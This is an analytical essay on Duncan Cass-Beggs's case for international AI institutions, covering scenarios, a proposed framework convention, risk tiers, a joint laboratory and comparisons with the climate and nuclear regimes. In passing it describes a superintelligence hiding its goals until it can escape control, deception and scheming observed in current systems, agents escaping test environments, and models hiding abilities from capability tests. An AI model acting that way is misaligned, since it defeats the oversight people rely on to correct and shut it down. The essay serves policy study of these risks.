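# Duncan Cass-Beggs's case for international coordination and institutions on AI risk

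## Who Duncan Cass-Beggs is and why he thinks national regulation is not enough

Duncan Cass-Beggs is a public policy specialist who directs the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. Before AI, he worked in strategic foresight, which studies possible futures to inform policy. He directed foresight work at Policy Horizons Canada, a federal government body, and from 2016 to 2022 at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). His case for international institutions on AI rests mainly on two texts. He wrote *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) with Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara, and *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) with Matthew da Mota, so the views in them are his co-authors' as much as his. The 2026 report also has an appendix of workshop participants'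 opinions.

Much of Cass-Beggs's argument concerns AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at those tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The AI powers are the states with jurisdiction over the most advanced developers, chiefly the United States and China. Middle powers are states such as Canada that have diplomatic and economic weight but no developers that advanced. A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims, principles and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep their promises.

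### The argument for going beyond national rules

Cass-Beggs and his colleagues accept that local and national governments can manage many AI issues. They sort risks by how far the harm reaches and how severe it is. A faulty medical diagnosis harms a patient, and an ordinary regulator can respond. The harm from weaponized AI or uncontrolled superintelligence would be global and possibly fatal. If AI advanced slowly and safety techniques improved, they expect governments could regulate most systems at home, with common rules only on a few matters such as protecting the most powerful models from theft. Cass-Beggs has also pressed for more national capacity. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, written before Canada led the G7 in 2025, he called for a Canadian AI safety institute and a counterpart inside government.

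Cass-Beggs's case for going beyond national regulation starts with harm that crosses borders. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system built in one country to design a pathogen, then releases it in another. The victims' government may have had excellent AI laws, but those laws did not cover the company that built the system. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that AI widens the range of actors who could do such damage, from rogue states to careless individuals. They concede that AI will also help defenders, but doubt that defence will always keep pace. This concession is important because a country can do much to defend itself without anyone else's agreement. It can harden its networks, restrict access to tools for synthesizing biological material and watch for new diseases, all of which Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend. Cross-border harm gives governments a good reason to cooperate, but it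 does not by itself show that national measures must fail.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also lists cross-border effects among the factors that determine which AI issues need international cooperation. Its other factors are the risk that companies will exploit differences between countries' rules, the weakness of some regulators, and the need for systems to work together across borders. All of these apply to AI that already exists. A government that thinks superintelligence is fantasy could still accept them as reasons to cooperate, though it would probably settle for much milder coordination than Cass-Beggs wants.

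Competition between countries makes national regulation look inadequate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a dilemma for any government deciding how much work and decision-making to hand to AI. A country that adopts too little falls behind in wealth and military strength, while one that adopts too much may end up with critical systems that fail in unforeseen ways, or with what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their economic and political role as machines take over work and decisions. A country might know exactly how much AI would suit it and still be unable to stop there, because a rival that went further would gain ground. All countries could therefore be better off if they held back together.

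Developers face the same problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. One would expect such a statement if the dilemma is real, although a conditional offer is easy to make.

With superintelligence, a deal among a few competitors is no longer enough. In the worst case that Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider, a superintelligence with its own goals hides them until it no longer needs human help, and by then nobody can stop it. A Canadian would be in the same danger whether the system came from California or Shenzhen, and the caution of nine developers would help little if a tenth was reckless. Prevention therefore has to reach every place where someone could build such a system, so Cass-Beggs and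 colleagues want their proposed safety protocol to start with a core group of states and eventually bind every state. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, similarly argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control.

This part of the argument matters most, and it depends on whether people could control an ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think control is highly unlikely on short timelines. They point out that leading experts say they do not yet know how to achieve it, and that researchers have already observed deception and scheming in current systems. More recently, AI agents have escaped their testing environments, and *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI site in December 2026, links those incidents to a sharper debate about risk. An escaped test agent is still very different from a machine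 that nobody can shut down. If an ASI turned out to be easy to control, the demand for a universal ban would lose its main support, and the question would become who controls the ASI.

In practice, Cass-Beggs and his colleagues initially ask only for a binding agreement between at least the leading AI powers. Such an agreement would cover most of the danger while only a few countries can train the most advanced systems. It would cover less if computing power became cheaper and algorithms more efficient, which they say could happen.

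Cass-Beggs also objects that AI development lacks legitimacy, and this would remain true even if every system were safe. A small, unrepresentative group of people in rich countries is deciding whether to build machines far more capable than humans, and everyone else will have to live with the result. *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, Trajectory Labs' announcement of a talk he gave in Toronto in 2026, applies this to Canada, which has no direct influence over the American or Chinese companies that will probably build the most powerful systems. No Canadian law can change that. The objection is a moral one, though, and governments constantly make choices about interest rates or carbon emissions that foreigners must put up with. It is strongest when everyone's survival is at stake. Even then, an assembly of governments, many of them unelected, may not represent humanity much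 better than the companies do.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also doubt that markets and national policies will spread the benefits of AI. They note that many people lack the means to use AI at all, citing International Telecommunication Union figures that put internet use at 37 percent in Africa and as high as 91 percent in Europe. Companies and individual governments have too little incentive to use AI for global public goods such as vaccines and green technology. A large share of the profits may also go to the few who control the most productive systems. One remedy they mention is the Windfall Clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues under which AI companies would commit to donating profits above a very high threshold, for example one percent of world economic output. They argue that companies should be made to commit before the profits arrive. National policy falls short here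 too because governments answer to their own voters. But later governments could correct an unfair distribution of wealth, unlike an extinction, so this concern does little to explain the urgency of their case.

### The Ottawa workshop and its five scenarios

On 26 March 2025, CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa with about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted their report's scenarios from a background paper that participants received beforehand, and they summarize the participants' views separately.

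The authors worked with three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Capability could follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth ending in ASI. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. There might be many developers at the frontier, two, or only one. These possibilities make 30 combinations, of which the authors chose five.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main risk | Cooperation it calls for |
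|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: little progress since 2026, but more reliable systems in wide use | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Some coordination against misuse, and stronger rules on autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice: very capable AI, short of AGI and mostly controllable | Economic upheaval, fragile critical systems, gradual disempowerment | Shared limits on adoption, and the means to slow or pause work towards AGI and ASI |
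| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | Catastrophic war between the companies or states that hold them | Agreements to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Joint checks so that the ASI serves humanity and not a faction |
| Rogue ASI: one or more ASIs that nobody controls | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | A binding agreement that stops anyone from building one |

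Every row includes a need for some cooperation, in large part because of how Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios. They deliberately favoured extreme cases because they think these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They left out a world that stops at AGI because they expect anyone with one human-level system to run many fast copies of it and reach ASI almost at once. They kept two scenarios with controllable ASI, which they consider improbable, because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. As a result, three of the five scenarios have superintelligence by 2030, but that proportion is not an estimate of probability. Their conclusion that governments may need international cooperation in most of these futures should be read with the same caution, because they chose futures with large and neglected dangers.

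Scenarios also become outdated quickly. The Centre for Future Generations published five comparable scenarios. In the slowest of these, AI models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning tasks, and a shortage of data limits progress. Events have already turned out differently. Nobody offered the scenario as a forecast, but the mismatch shows how little governments can learn from scenarios about what will happen.

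A day like the one in Ottawa is better at exposing what officials have not prepared for. Participants asked for early warning of new capabilities, concrete measures with agreed responses when AI crosses a threshold, and emergency plans in case an ASI appears. Several said it was the first time people from such different backgrounds had discussed these questions together. More than a year later, Canada published a national AI strategy that did not address security or military matters. The Network for Strategic Analysis noted this omission in *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, where it put that question to da Mota and three other experts.

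The discussions also revealed some assumptions. The group that imagined a single ASI under Chinese control identified no benefits, and some of its members called this the worst possible outcome. The group that imagined it under US control debated both benefits and dangers. One participant noted that the scenarios with ASI in the fewest hands were the riskiest. That observation is in some tension with the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues to restrict AI that is too risky for companies or single states, but still tolerable, to one joint international laboratory.

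### Would laws in Washington and Beijing be enough?

If the most dangerous systems are likely to come from American or Chinese companies, strict laws in those two countries might seem to make a treaty unnecessary. According to the historian Niall Ferguson, neither country is close to having such laws. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) finds no meaningful regulation of the race between companies or the race between the superpowers, and writes that the US government has resisted initiatives by individual states and left the matter to Congress. But legislators could still pass strict laws, so the current lack of them doesn't show whether they would work.

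Cass-Beggs answers that each side needs assurance that the other is also holding back. A government that restrains its own companies takes a risk if its rival is only pretending to do the same. A foreign law offers limited assurance, because a legislature can repeal it and a secret military programme may ignore it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues stress that states have a strong incentive to break joint commitments for advantage, and they conclude that safety will require agreements that others can verify and enforce. Campaigners for slower AI development have come to a similar view. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 report in which they call for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown".

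In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the common belief that China would press on with AI if the United States slowed down. If Graylin is right, the two countries might restrain themselves in parallel, and domestic law would achieve more than Cass-Beggs expects. But each country would still want to verify that the other had slowed, and a way to do that is a large part of what Cass-Beggs is asking for.

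A British minister drew a different lesson in January 2026, when the House of Lords heard a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. The minister argued that Britain's best protection was to aim for global leadership in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Leadership may well bring expertise and international influence, but it would not prevent an accident in someone else's data centre. If every government followed the same advice, they would produce the race that worries Cass-Beggs.

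A treaty also leaves countries unsure whether others are complying. Participants in Ottawa imagined a country that signs an agreement, pretends to destroy its ASI and carries on in secret. The argument against relying on domestic law therefore works only if international verification can detect violations that other governments would otherwise miss. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that many of the technologies needed for verification are not ready.

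### How urgent is it?

Negotiating treaties takes time, so the case for starting now depends partly on how soon dangerous systems could arrive. Cass-Beggs has become more worried that they could arrive soon. In 2024 he and his co-authors allowed for a small possibility that AI posing global-scale risks would appear within a few years. In the 2026 report, he and da Mota write that AGI and ASI could be as little as one or two years away. According to the announcement of his Toronto talk, most informed estimates range from two to ten years.

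Others expect AGI to take longer. Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that most experts predict AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted ministers to attend to the small British AI companies competing now. The government's position is less dismissive. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledges considerable uncertainty about AGI and ASI but says the possibility must be taken seriously.

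Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only 5%, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans for it. They use the figure as an illustration, not an estimate, and it is lower than some cautious forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for a study published in 2024, and the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone can agree with Lord Ranger about the most likely date and still accept the premise of the 5% argument.

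The chance of disaster is lower than the 5% chance of AGI or ASI, since AGI or ASI might not end in catastrophe. If one such outcome in ten did, the combined risk would be 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5% over five years, which is roughly 0.1% a year. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention that nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. A 0.1% risk is ten times that limit, and the accident would be far worse. On the 5% assumption, AI would come within the nuclear limit only if the chance of AGI or ASI ending in catastrophe were below 1%, which few people who have studied the control problem would promise.

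The illustration supports preparation, but it is harder to say whether it supports everything the paper proposes. The paper separates "no regrets" measures, such as incident monitoring and protection for whistleblowers, which would help in most futures, from "necessary bets", such as the ability to prevent the creation of ASI anywhere in the world. It recommends possibly implementing both as soon as possible, whereas the usual advice would be to carry out the first and keep the second ready. It describes the cost of acting now as relatively modest. That seems right for protecting whistleblowers, but a small probability cannot justify a worldwide power to stop AI research without some estimate of how much benefit would be lost and how intrusive it would be. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) raises a related worry about warnings from the AI industry. It argues that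 governments should take Anthropic's warnings seriously, but not use them as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

The best evidence for urgency may be that part of one scenario could come true early. In the Precarious Precipice of 2030, agents can complete coding and engineering tasks that would take a human expert several hours or days. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measured progress toward this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite. They timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimated how long a task could be before an AI agent's success rate fell to 50%. For the best model of early 2025, that length was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings would bring it to between six and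 seven hours by the end of 2026. On that trend, agents would reach the lower end of the scenario's range years before 2030, though they would fail half the time, unlike the agents in the scenario.

The scenario includes millions of humanoid robots at work as well as AI that completes long software tasks. AI research in the scenario has hit a bottleneck. AI greatly speeds up the human engineers, but the obstacles they meet are getting harder, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or accelerating. Cass-Beggs and da Mota place that world one scientific advance away from AGI or ASI. If software agents like those in the scenario arrive well before 2030, governments may have less time to prepare for that advance than the scenario's date suggests.

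## What international bodies would do

Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that the framework convention itself should set up little more than a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the states that signed, which would help states reach agreement quickly. The first protocol would set up most of the institutions. It would cover AI risks to global public safety, mainly weaponization and loss of control.

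### The five bodies

The protocol would need a political council to decide how much global risk is acceptable, what a joint AI laboratory should work on, and how to respond when someone breaks the rules. The council could also amend the protocol and hold deliberative assemblies. A scientific commission would advise the council. Its experts would estimate how dangerous different types of AI are and revise those estimates as the technology and safety methods changed.

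An agency would write common standards for licensing AI developers, AI users and the companies that supply computing power. It would accredit national organizations to license and audit companies, and would do that work itself only in countries that had none. It would also monitor whether states and firms were complying. A joint laboratory would carry out safety research and build the systems that no one else may build. An adjudicator would settle disputes between states and hear cases from countries whose laws do not cover the harm involved.

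The agency and the adjudicator would rely on governments to carry out their recommendations. When the agency found a violation, it would recommend a response to the member states. The adjudicator would recommend remedies or penalties to the council.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that states could adapt existing organizations for these roles, but do not say which organization would fill which role. The commission would produce something like the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that governments supported after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. National AI safety institutes, which governments agreed to form into a network at the next summit, in Seoul, could test models for the licensing system. It is much harder to think of an existing body that could become the council or the laboratory.

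### The four risk tiers

An AI system's risk tier would determine how strictly the bodies treated it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the tiers in words and leave the numerical limits to politicians. The limits in the last column of this table are invented examples of how the scheme could work.

| Tier | International rule | Invented limit: chance per year of causing a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
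| 1. Negligible risk | No common restriction, though shared liability rules may apply | Below 1 in 10 million |
| 2. Manageable risk | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 3. Tolerable risk | Only the joint laboratory may build and run the system | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4. Unacceptable risk | Nobody may build the system until better safety methods reduce the risk | Above 1 in 10,000 |

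A tier-two licence could require an outside safety evaluation and security good enough to stop determined hackers from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The tier-three restriction is meant to end the race between companies and countries, which tempts them to cut corners on safety.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go straight to halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Today's safe applications would remain available. The four tiers could also lead to a halt, but only after experts had judged the next systems too dangerous, so the tiered scheme depends much more on good risk assessment.

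### One model's path through the system

Suppose a company plans to train a model that could do much of a virologist's work. It applies to its national licensing body, which asks the commission for an assessment. The commission's scientists study tests of the company's previous model and of small trial versions of the new one, but they disagree about the yearly chance of a global catastrophe, with credible estimates ranging from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 20,000.

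The lowest estimate would put the model in tier two, and the highest would put it in tier three. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend that regulators use the most conservative estimates in the reasonable range when scientists disagree, so the company does not get its licence.

The joint laboratory might still build the model, but only if the agency recommended it and the council agreed that the global benefits, perhaps faster work on vaccines, justified the risk. The company could also come back with new tests. If these brought the highest credible estimate down to 1 in 200,000, the model would fall into tier two and the company could have its licence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want developers to have this incentive to improve the science of measuring risk.

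If the company trained the model in secret, it would need a lot of computing power from a supplier that would also be licensed. The agency might detect the training through its monitoring. The company's government would then have to stop the work, because each party to the protocol promises to enforce the common standards on its own territory. If that government refused, the agency would recommend a response, the adjudicator would rule on any dispute, and the council would decide on sanctions, the system's last means of enforcement.

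### Slow progress and fast progress

The same model could be treated very differently in the two cases that Cass-Beggs and colleagues use to illustrate the protocol. In the slow case, where researchers also find good ways to control AI, the virology model would probably get its licence. The main common rules would be protection against theft and a ban on openly releasing models that could cause widespread harm. Few systems, if any, would have to go to the joint laboratory, and none would be in tier four.

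In the other case, AI advances quickly and nobody has a reliable way to control it. The licensing system would have to stop its members from building dangerous models and stop everyone else from getting the computing power to build them. Many of the most advanced systems would belong in the joint laboratory. Even its staff would not train the most powerful models possible, in case these escaped human control.

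This flexibility is one of the proposal's main attractions, since governments could sign without first agreeing on a forecast. But they would have to accept some intrusive powers that they might never need. Even if AI progressed slowly, the agency would have to monitor large data centres, or it could miss a shift to faster progress.

### Who decides how much risk is too much?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have scientists estimate how large a risk is and politicians decide whether to accept it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make the same division in 2026, and add that citizens and civil society should ideally take part in the political decision. The division makes sense because a virologist knows better than a government minister whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but has no special right to decide that billions of people should live with the danger.

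The two jobs are hard to keep apart, though, because someone has to decide which estimates are reasonable. Some researchers expect any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. If the commission counts their view as reasonable, the most conservative estimate puts every such system in tier four, which leaves the council very little to decide. If it excludes their view, its scientists have made a choice with enormous political consequences.

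The conservative rule, which takes the highest credible estimate of a risk, does not always give a much higher figure than averaging would. If two equally credible experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, half the higher estimate. The gap is wider when only one of many experts gives the high estimate. If nine say 1 in 1 million and one says 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 10,000, and the rule gives a figure ten times higher. Such caution is easy to defend when the harm would be permanent, but delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have sped up medical research. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the council to weigh benefits against risks, but they do not say which estimate of the benefits it should use when experts disagree about those too.

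The council would also need to limit the combined risk from all systems, which assessing them one at a time would not do. Under the invented limits, a model with a risk of just under 1 in 100,000 a year could get a licence. A hundred such models, if their risks were independent, would together carry a risk of almost 1 in 1,000 a year, nearly ten times the level at which a single model would be banned.

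### Measuring the risk

All of this depends on scientists being able to quantify the risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage, and they ask whether anyone can obtain enough assurance about an unprecedented technology. The commission's task would be especially hard because it would often have to judge a model before anyone had built it.

Regulators find training compute attractive. It is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model, and the developer can calculate it in advance. For example, 30,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take a little over three months to carry out 10^26 operations. A project of that size is hard to hide. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) defines frontier AI partly by its training compute and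 shows how control over compute could support four arrangements, including domestic regulation and a US-led partnership with allies.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, however. If a developer found a more efficient training method and built a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a licensing system that began at 10^26 would not cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold, but the system would then cover more harmless models, and they would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power when it runs, which a limit on training compute does not restrict. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the balance between these two uses of compute among the uncertainties about AI's future.

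Compute still works as a first filter. A large training run could trigger an assessment, and tests of the model's abilities could then decide its tier. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the commission to use both kinds of evidence. Participants in the Ottawa workshop also wanted thresholds based on capabilities. They recommended that scientists define the abilities that could lead to a rogue ASI, and that developers be required to get permission before building a system beyond that threshold. A capability threshold would catch an efficient but dangerous model that a compute threshold missed, provided that the tests were good enough and the model did not hide its abilities.

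### The joint laboratory

The laboratory is the most unusual of the five bodies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* had already proposed the idea in 2023, as a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. The proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues is somewhat more permissive, since it would still let companies develop anything in the first two tiers.

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, consider how such a laboratory might work if states were ready for ambitious cooperation. They compare it with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would race to build AGI much as the United States raced to build the atomic bomb. They look to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens, for its procedures and decision-making. They also discuss how to keep sensitive research from leaking, and what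 staff should do if their work produces a threat to global security.

An AI laboratory can probably learn a lot from biosafety laboratories about drills, access rules and when to stop an experiment. The comparison is limited, though, because a sufficiently capable AI might look for weaknesses in its containment, which a virus does not do. Countries also run their own high-containment laboratories, so these offer no precedent for a facility with a worldwide monopoly.

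### Could rival armies keep the laboratory honest?

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that international control might be the best protection against tyranny in the Hyperpower scenario, which has a single controllable ASI. They argue this even though a monopoly on the most powerful AI would obviously attract anyone who wanted to rule the world.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that national checks and balances are too weak to guard against the misuse of an ASI. Courts and legislatures can restrain a leader in normal times, but a faction that controlled both an ASI and the army could crush its opponents. Even an old and stable democracy might not survive that. They therefore suggest placing the ASI under an organization whose members include rival military superpowers. If one of them tried to seize the system, the others could threaten to retaliate. On this view, an American might be safer with an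 ASI under international control than with one controlled by the US government.

Threats might discourage a country from trying to seize the system, but they would be useless once it had succeeded, because in the same scenario whoever controls an ASI is practically omnipotent against everyone else. So the members would have to make any takeover slow and easy to spot. They could, for instance, require staff from several countries to operate the system together and give each country a way to shut it down. But then any member could also halt the laboratory's work over an unrelated dispute.

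Rival powers might also agree to share control, which would make them safe from one another but leave everyone else at their mercy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that a small international faction could capture the organization. They say its founders would have to design it carefully to prevent this, but they do not offer a design in that report.

The choice of members would affect how well the argument works. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back one leading laboratory together instead of racing. This would include the two most important rivals but do little to protect anyone else from an agreement between them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organization Forethought, concentrates on coalitions of democracies that include the United States. It tentatively favours a US-led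 project modelled on Intelsat, the international venture that set up the first global communications satellite network, with the benefits shared widely with countries outside the project. Such a coalition may well be easier to form, and Forethought expects it to be much less risky than a purely American project. But America's allies could hardly threaten the United States with military retaliation, so the project would need some other safeguard against a takeover by Washington.

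### What happens if the council cannot agree?

Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say who would sit on the council or how it would vote. The major powers would be more likely to join if they had vetoes, as five countries do on the United Nations Security Council, but any of them could then block sanctions against itself.

A deadlock would not always be dangerous. The laboratory would need the council's permission to build a system above the licensing limit, so if the members could not agree, nobody would build it. Separating science from politics would also help. Once the council had set its limits, the commission could raise its risk estimate for a type of AI when new evidence appeared, and that AI would move into a stricter tier without another political argument about how much risk to accept. The council would still have to agree on the limits first, and again each time it wanted to punish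 a violation. States could settle the initial limits in the protocol itself, but they could not settle in advance whether governments would punish a powerful country.

### The case for a network instead

Some governance experts doubt that states should build anything so centralized. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution think tank, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that only networked, distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI. They would expand the existing network rather than consolidate it. That network includes the G7, which has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and has planned with the OECD how to monitor it. The Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights, and the UN is holding its own discussions on AI.

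Members of a network can start work without waiting for a global treaty, and a dispute in one organization need not stop the others. Nobody can control the whole system by taking over a single institution. If one group chooses a bad standard, another can try a better one.

Cass-Beggs's proposal already has some of these features, since accredited national bodies would do most of the licensing. A network of safety institutes could also do much of the commission's work. The disagreement is over the council's binding decisions and the laboratory's monopoly. Governments may never need either if AI advances slowly and safety methods improve, and a good network could handle most of what remains. But if AI advances quickly without reliable controls, the network might identify a dangerous model in time to warn everyone and still have no authority to stop a government that wanted to build it anyway.

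## What he takes from nuclear, climate and other regimes

In a footnote to the 2024 paper, Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nuclear energy, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change, aviation and financial institutions as "partial models" for governing AI, but he does not offer any existing treaty as a template. They give four reasons why AI is arguably harder to govern: the consequences could be larger, there is less room for error, companies and governments have strong incentives to break joint commitments, and compliance would be difficult to check and enforce in practice.

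The world has survived failures of older regimes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty remained in force for other states. If a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence failed once in this way, there might be no chance to try again.

The incentive to cheat is harder to judge. A country that misses its climate target saves some money and warms the planet slightly for everyone. The temptation would be far greater with ASI, because a country that secretly built one it could control could dominate all the others. But a government that expected to lose control of the ASI would gain nothing by cheating. The temptation therefore depends on whether governments believe they could control an ASI, so convincing them of the danger could improve compliance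 as much as threatening them with sanctions.

### The two-step treaty

Cass-Beggs and colleagues model their main proposal, a convention with separate protocols, on the United Nations conventions on climate change and transnational organized crime. States would agree on the convention first and then negotiate each protocol separately, so a dispute over one subject need not delay the rest. The paper sketches nine possible protocols, including ones on access to AI tools, military uses and the possible emergence of sentient AI. Safety would come first because the harm could be catastrophic and come soon. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also expect governments to agree more easily on avoiding mass death than on sharing profits, for example.

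They write that such harm could be possible "within even just a few years, or less". The United Nations' dates for the climate and ozone treaties show how long the two steps can take.

| Step | Climate | Ozone |
|---|---|---|
| Convention concluded | 9 May 1992 | 22 March 1985 |
| Convention in force | 21 March 1994 | 22 September 1988 |
| First protocol concluded | 11 December 1997 (Kyoto) | 16 September 1987 (Montreal) |
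| First protocol in force | 16 February 2005 | 1 January 1989 |
| Time from first conclusion to protocol in force | 12 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |

The Kyoto Protocol committed industrialized countries to stabilize their emissions, which the climate convention had only encouraged. It could not take effect until at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, then the world's top polluter according to UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005), signed the protocol but never ratified it. The other countries reached the threshold only when Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later. Its limits applied to emissions from 2008 to 2012, so they began more than 15 years after states concluded the convention.

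An AI protocol would face a similar problem. If it needed ratification by both the United States and China, either could hold it up indefinitely. If it did not, it could take effect without the country whose companies it most needed to cover.

The ozone treaties are a more hopeful precedent. The Montreal Protocol turned the principles of the Vienna Convention into binding rules and a programme to phase out ozone-depleting substances, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The chemicals were fairly few, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. The most advanced AI also comes from a small number of companies, which should help. Less dangerous AI might serve as a substitute, but only if companies and governments believed they were not giving up a decisive advantage.

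If states concluded an AI convention in January 2027 and then moved as fast as they did on ozone, a safety protocol would take effect in October 2030. If they moved at the pace they did on climate, it would take effect in October 2039. Both dates leave out the time needed to negotiate the convention itself. Cass-Beggs now thinks ASI could be only one or two years away, in which case even the ozone pace would be too slow.

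States do not have to take the steps in order, however. They concluded the Montreal Protocol a year before the Vienna Convention took effect. The UN adopted its organized crime convention in November 2000 together with protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a similar approach for AI, with states adopting the convention and first protocols as soon as possible and improving them later. In that case the convention would do little to speed up the safety protocol, and its main value would be to provide a framework for addressing the other subjects.

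A crisis could also speed up agreement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point to the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as events that suddenly made governments willing to do things they had ruled out. It makes sense to have a treaty ready for such a moment, but waiting for a crisis is risky because it might be the catastrophe the treaty was supposed to prevent.

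Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), examine the general case for a framework convention on AI. They thank Cass-Beggs and Clare for comments, so their chapter is not an entirely outside view. They think that without a shared treaty, one set of rules might form around the United States and its allies, and another around China and countries of the Global South that feel excluded. Both groups might be able to sign a vague agreement. A framework convention also suits a technology whose effects are uncertain, because detailed treaties are very hard to amend and states could be stuck with poor rules for decades.

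They describe serious drawbacks. Some governments will do only the minimum that a vague treaty requires. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political deadlock, so its protocols will probably be hard to negotiate too. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have more specific duties and stronger means of carrying them out.

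Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would cover AI broadly but set detailed duties wherever states already agree. An international institution would start verifying compliance at once. The convention would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set deadlines. It could reserve some benefits of AI for countries that comply, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime rewards its members.

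The convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose contains much less, because it leaves most institutions to the first protocol. If that protocol stalled, states would have a conference and no limits on dangerous AI. A hybrid would leave them with some limits, but they would have to agree on those before signing anything. Villalobos and Maas count UN resolutions on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI as common ground, but a government can vote for such a resolution without wanting inspectors in its data centres. If states have only a few years to act, the hybrid may still be the better gamble, because a vague convention with a slow protocol would probably come too late.

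### One chance in 10,000

Cass-Beggs takes from nuclear safety the idea of putting a number on acceptable risk. He and his colleagues attribute the nuclear limit to a 1999 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which put the yearly chance of severe core damage at below one in 10,000. They offer this figure as a reference point for political debate and do not propose it as the limit for AI.

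A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would be very loose for AI. If ten systems each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe in any given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% over ten years (1 − 0.9999^100) and about 9.5% over a century.

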